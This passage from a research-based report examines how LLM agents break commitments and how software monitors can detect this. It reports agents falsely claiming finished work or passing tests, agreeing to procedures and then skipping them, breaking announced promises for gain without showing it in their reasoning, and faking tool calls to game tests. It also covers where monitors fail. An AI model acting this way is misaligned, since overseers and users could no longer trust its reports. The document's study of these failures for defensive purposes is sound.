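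With only 50 cases, the true share of broken commitments could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%. The largest category is also a problem for registries, because a list of commitments doesn't help an agent that ignores it.

In one case, an agent promised to add two settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to a shared component. It later reported that it had added both. The merged code contained only `fallback_processor`, so the tests failed. The other agent could not have discovered this earlier, because it had no access to its partner's copy of the code.

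Larger groups did worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Newer models may cope better with larger groups, at least in other settings. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the strongest models' success rates were comparatively stable.

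A later study of the programming tasks suggests that agents still do worse in pairs than alone. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 of the tasks. A single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic, a system that enforces working rules while the agents run, solved 28. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the pair was better than one agent, but the result suggests that most of the loss from working in pairs is avoidable. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the original 652 tasks from their full test because they judged them broken, so the success rates in the first study may be too low.

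### Agreeing to a procedure and then skipping it

An agent may break a promise about code because the work is hard. Other experiments tested promises that agents could easily have kept, unlike the empty promises Tang and colleagues studied.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models to check 50 files by opening each one individually, though they also had a tool that could read many files at once. Given only this instruction, the models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of 60 sessions but never followed it. When the prompt also forbade reading files in batches, four models complied at least 90% of the time, but GPT-4o still never did.

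Compliance also depended on the type of task. Agents that had to record a reason for each decision did so 97% of the time, but agents that had to mask personal data before analysing it did so only 4% of the time. Shin suggests that training rewards detailed explanations but not following steps in the right order. All the models are now old, so current rates may differ.

Readers could not reliably tell from an agent's reply whether the agent had followed the procedure. Shin showed nine people the replies from 15 sessions in which the agent had complied, and the majority did not identify any of them correctly. Language models that judged a larger set of replies were right 40% to 53% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A program that read the log of tool calls was right at least 95% of the time. Detecting noncompliance was useful because a single correction message led the agents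 to follow the procedure in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

### When breaking a promise pays

Agents may also have a reason to break their commitments. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a move in a simple game, then let it choose its actual move in private.

In one game, each of three players has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If all three players announce that they will contribute everything and then do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one keeps its tokens instead, it ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

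Across six games, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with individual models ranging from 29% to 68%. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of those to gain at its expense. In most cases, their written reasoning showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise, so a monitor that searched that reasoning for admissions would miss most violations.

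These rates probably overstate how often business agents would break promises, because the researchers chose the announcements, told the models to maximise their own payoff and imposed no penalty for breaking a promise. The experiment does show that a model may announce an action and then not carry it out.

### Five promises that all have to hold

When a job depends on several promises, it can fail much more often than any single promise does. Suppose agents keep each promise with probability 0.76 and a job depends on five. If the promises are independent, they keep all five with probability 0.76⁵, or about 25%. To finish the job 90% of the time, they would have to keep each promise about 98% of the time.

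The result can be very different if the promises are not independent:

| How the promises are related | Chance that agents keep all five |
|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 76% |
| They are independent | 25% |
| A shortage means at least one always fails | 0% |

The last row describes joint infeasibility. Suppose a workshop promises five repairs but has time for only four, and chooses at random which one to drop. Each customer gets their repair 80% of the time, but the workshop never completes all five. The whole set of promises therefore needs its own check, even when each promise is usually kept.

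Agents running on the same model may often fail together. In Shin's experiment, every agent skipped the file procedure and nearly every agent recorded its reasons, so failures depended more on the type of task than on chance. If one agent breaks such a promise, a backup agent on the same model will probably break it too.

Shared failures also make it harder to plan for losses. If agents in a marketplace make 1,000 promises a day and keep each one independently with probability 0.76, about 240 will fail on an average day, and rarely more than 280. If the promises all succeed or fail together, none may fail on most days and all 1,000 on the others.

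### Tracking commitments while agents work

Since agents may not keep their commitments, someone has to monitor the agents after the check. The simplest monitor keeps a list of open commitments and reports any that are still open at their deadlines. By then it is often too late to help the creditor. Intermediate deadlines give an earlier warning. For example, an agent that owes a report on Friday might also have to deliver a draft on Wednesday.

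The agent's own plan is a poor substitute for such deadlines. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. In sessions where a stated plan could be compared with a log of actions, agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps on average. But developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan. Agents often seem to drop a step because they have found another way to do the work, so a monitor that reported every dropped step would raise many false alarms.

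A better method is to check whether an agent's actions still bring the promised result closer. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, give the example of a box that a truck has to take to an airport, where a plane will pick it up. Every plan for this delivery has to include certain stages, called landmarks, such as having the box in the truck and then having the truck at the airport. The monitor works in three steps:

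1. After each action, it estimates the remaining distance to the goal and to the next landmarks.
2. If the action has not brought them closer, for example because the truck drove away from the box, it counts the action as unhelpful.
3. Once there are more unhelpful actions than the creditor allows, it reports that the debtor has abandoned the commitment.

If the creditor sets this limit too low, the monitor will raise an alarm when the truck makes a short detour to deliver something else, but if it is too high, the plane may leave before the creditor gets a warning. The monitor can also detect some actions that make the goal impossible, such as using up something that the agent can't replace.

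In experiments on standard planning problems, the method detected nearly all abandoned commitments. But it needs a formal description of the goal and the possible actions, and it assumes the creditor can see everything the debtor does. A company can log its own agents' tool calls, but a customer in an open marketplace usually can't see what a seller's agent does.

A monitor that only counts unhelpful actions would also miss an agent that does nothing. To catch this, the monitor needs the latest time at which the agent can start and still finish. For a report that takes a full working day and is due on Friday evening, the monitor should raise an alarm if the agent has not started by Friday morning.

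### Asking for evidence of completion

A monitor also has to detect when a commitment has been fulfilled, and the agent's own report is not enough. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 recent models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files.

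Agents that falsely claimed to have completed a review missed 58.2% of the faults that the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Sharing the work with other agents led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so these rates may not apply to simpler work.

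Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found similar claims in real sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had searched the test files but not run any tests. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more closely its report tended to resemble that plan. A creditor who compares the report with the plan may therefore see a match even though the agent did something else.

Evidence that an agent kept a commitment should come from a source the agent does not control, such as a log kept by other software or a test run by the creditor. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents trying to game a test had faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. An ordinary program could have caught the missing `max_batch_size` setting by checking the agent's copy for it before accepting the agent's report. Myers, in *AI Coding Agents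 Fail at Teamwork*, suggests better periodic checks of how well the agents' code fits together.

Having software enforce the requirement for evidence also helps. In another experiment by Du and colleagues, new agents inherited working rules from an earlier team, such as requiring a review and up-to-date tests before a change to shared code. The agents got 25.4% of their work right without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

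### Which failures a monitor catches in time

| Failure | Earliest sign | Can the creditor still avoid harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to other work | several unhelpful actions | often, if the creditor can see them |
| The agent never starts | the latest possible starting time passes | only if someone else can take over immediately |
| The agent reports work it has not done | the evidence is missing | yes, if the creditor checks before relying on the report |
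| The agent skips a step, such as masking personal data | it begins the next step | only if software stops it there |
| The agent breaks the promise in one act, such as selling a reserved item | the act itself | no, unless software blocks the act |

Monitoring is least useful for promises that an agent can break in a single act. In the game with tokens, the other players learn about a broken promise only when they receive too little. Monitoring a promise to keep data secret has the same problem, because the first violation may do all the damage.

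Software can prevent some of these violations by taking the decision away from the agent, for example by collecting each player's tokens as soon as the player promises them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested several kinds of contract between self-interested LLM agents bargaining over resources. Contracts that could be turned into programs consistently worked better than the others. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for coding agents, in which each agent declares what it will change and software enforces the declaration. Its planned test on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench had not yet taken place. Neither approach can make an agent read every document it promised to review.
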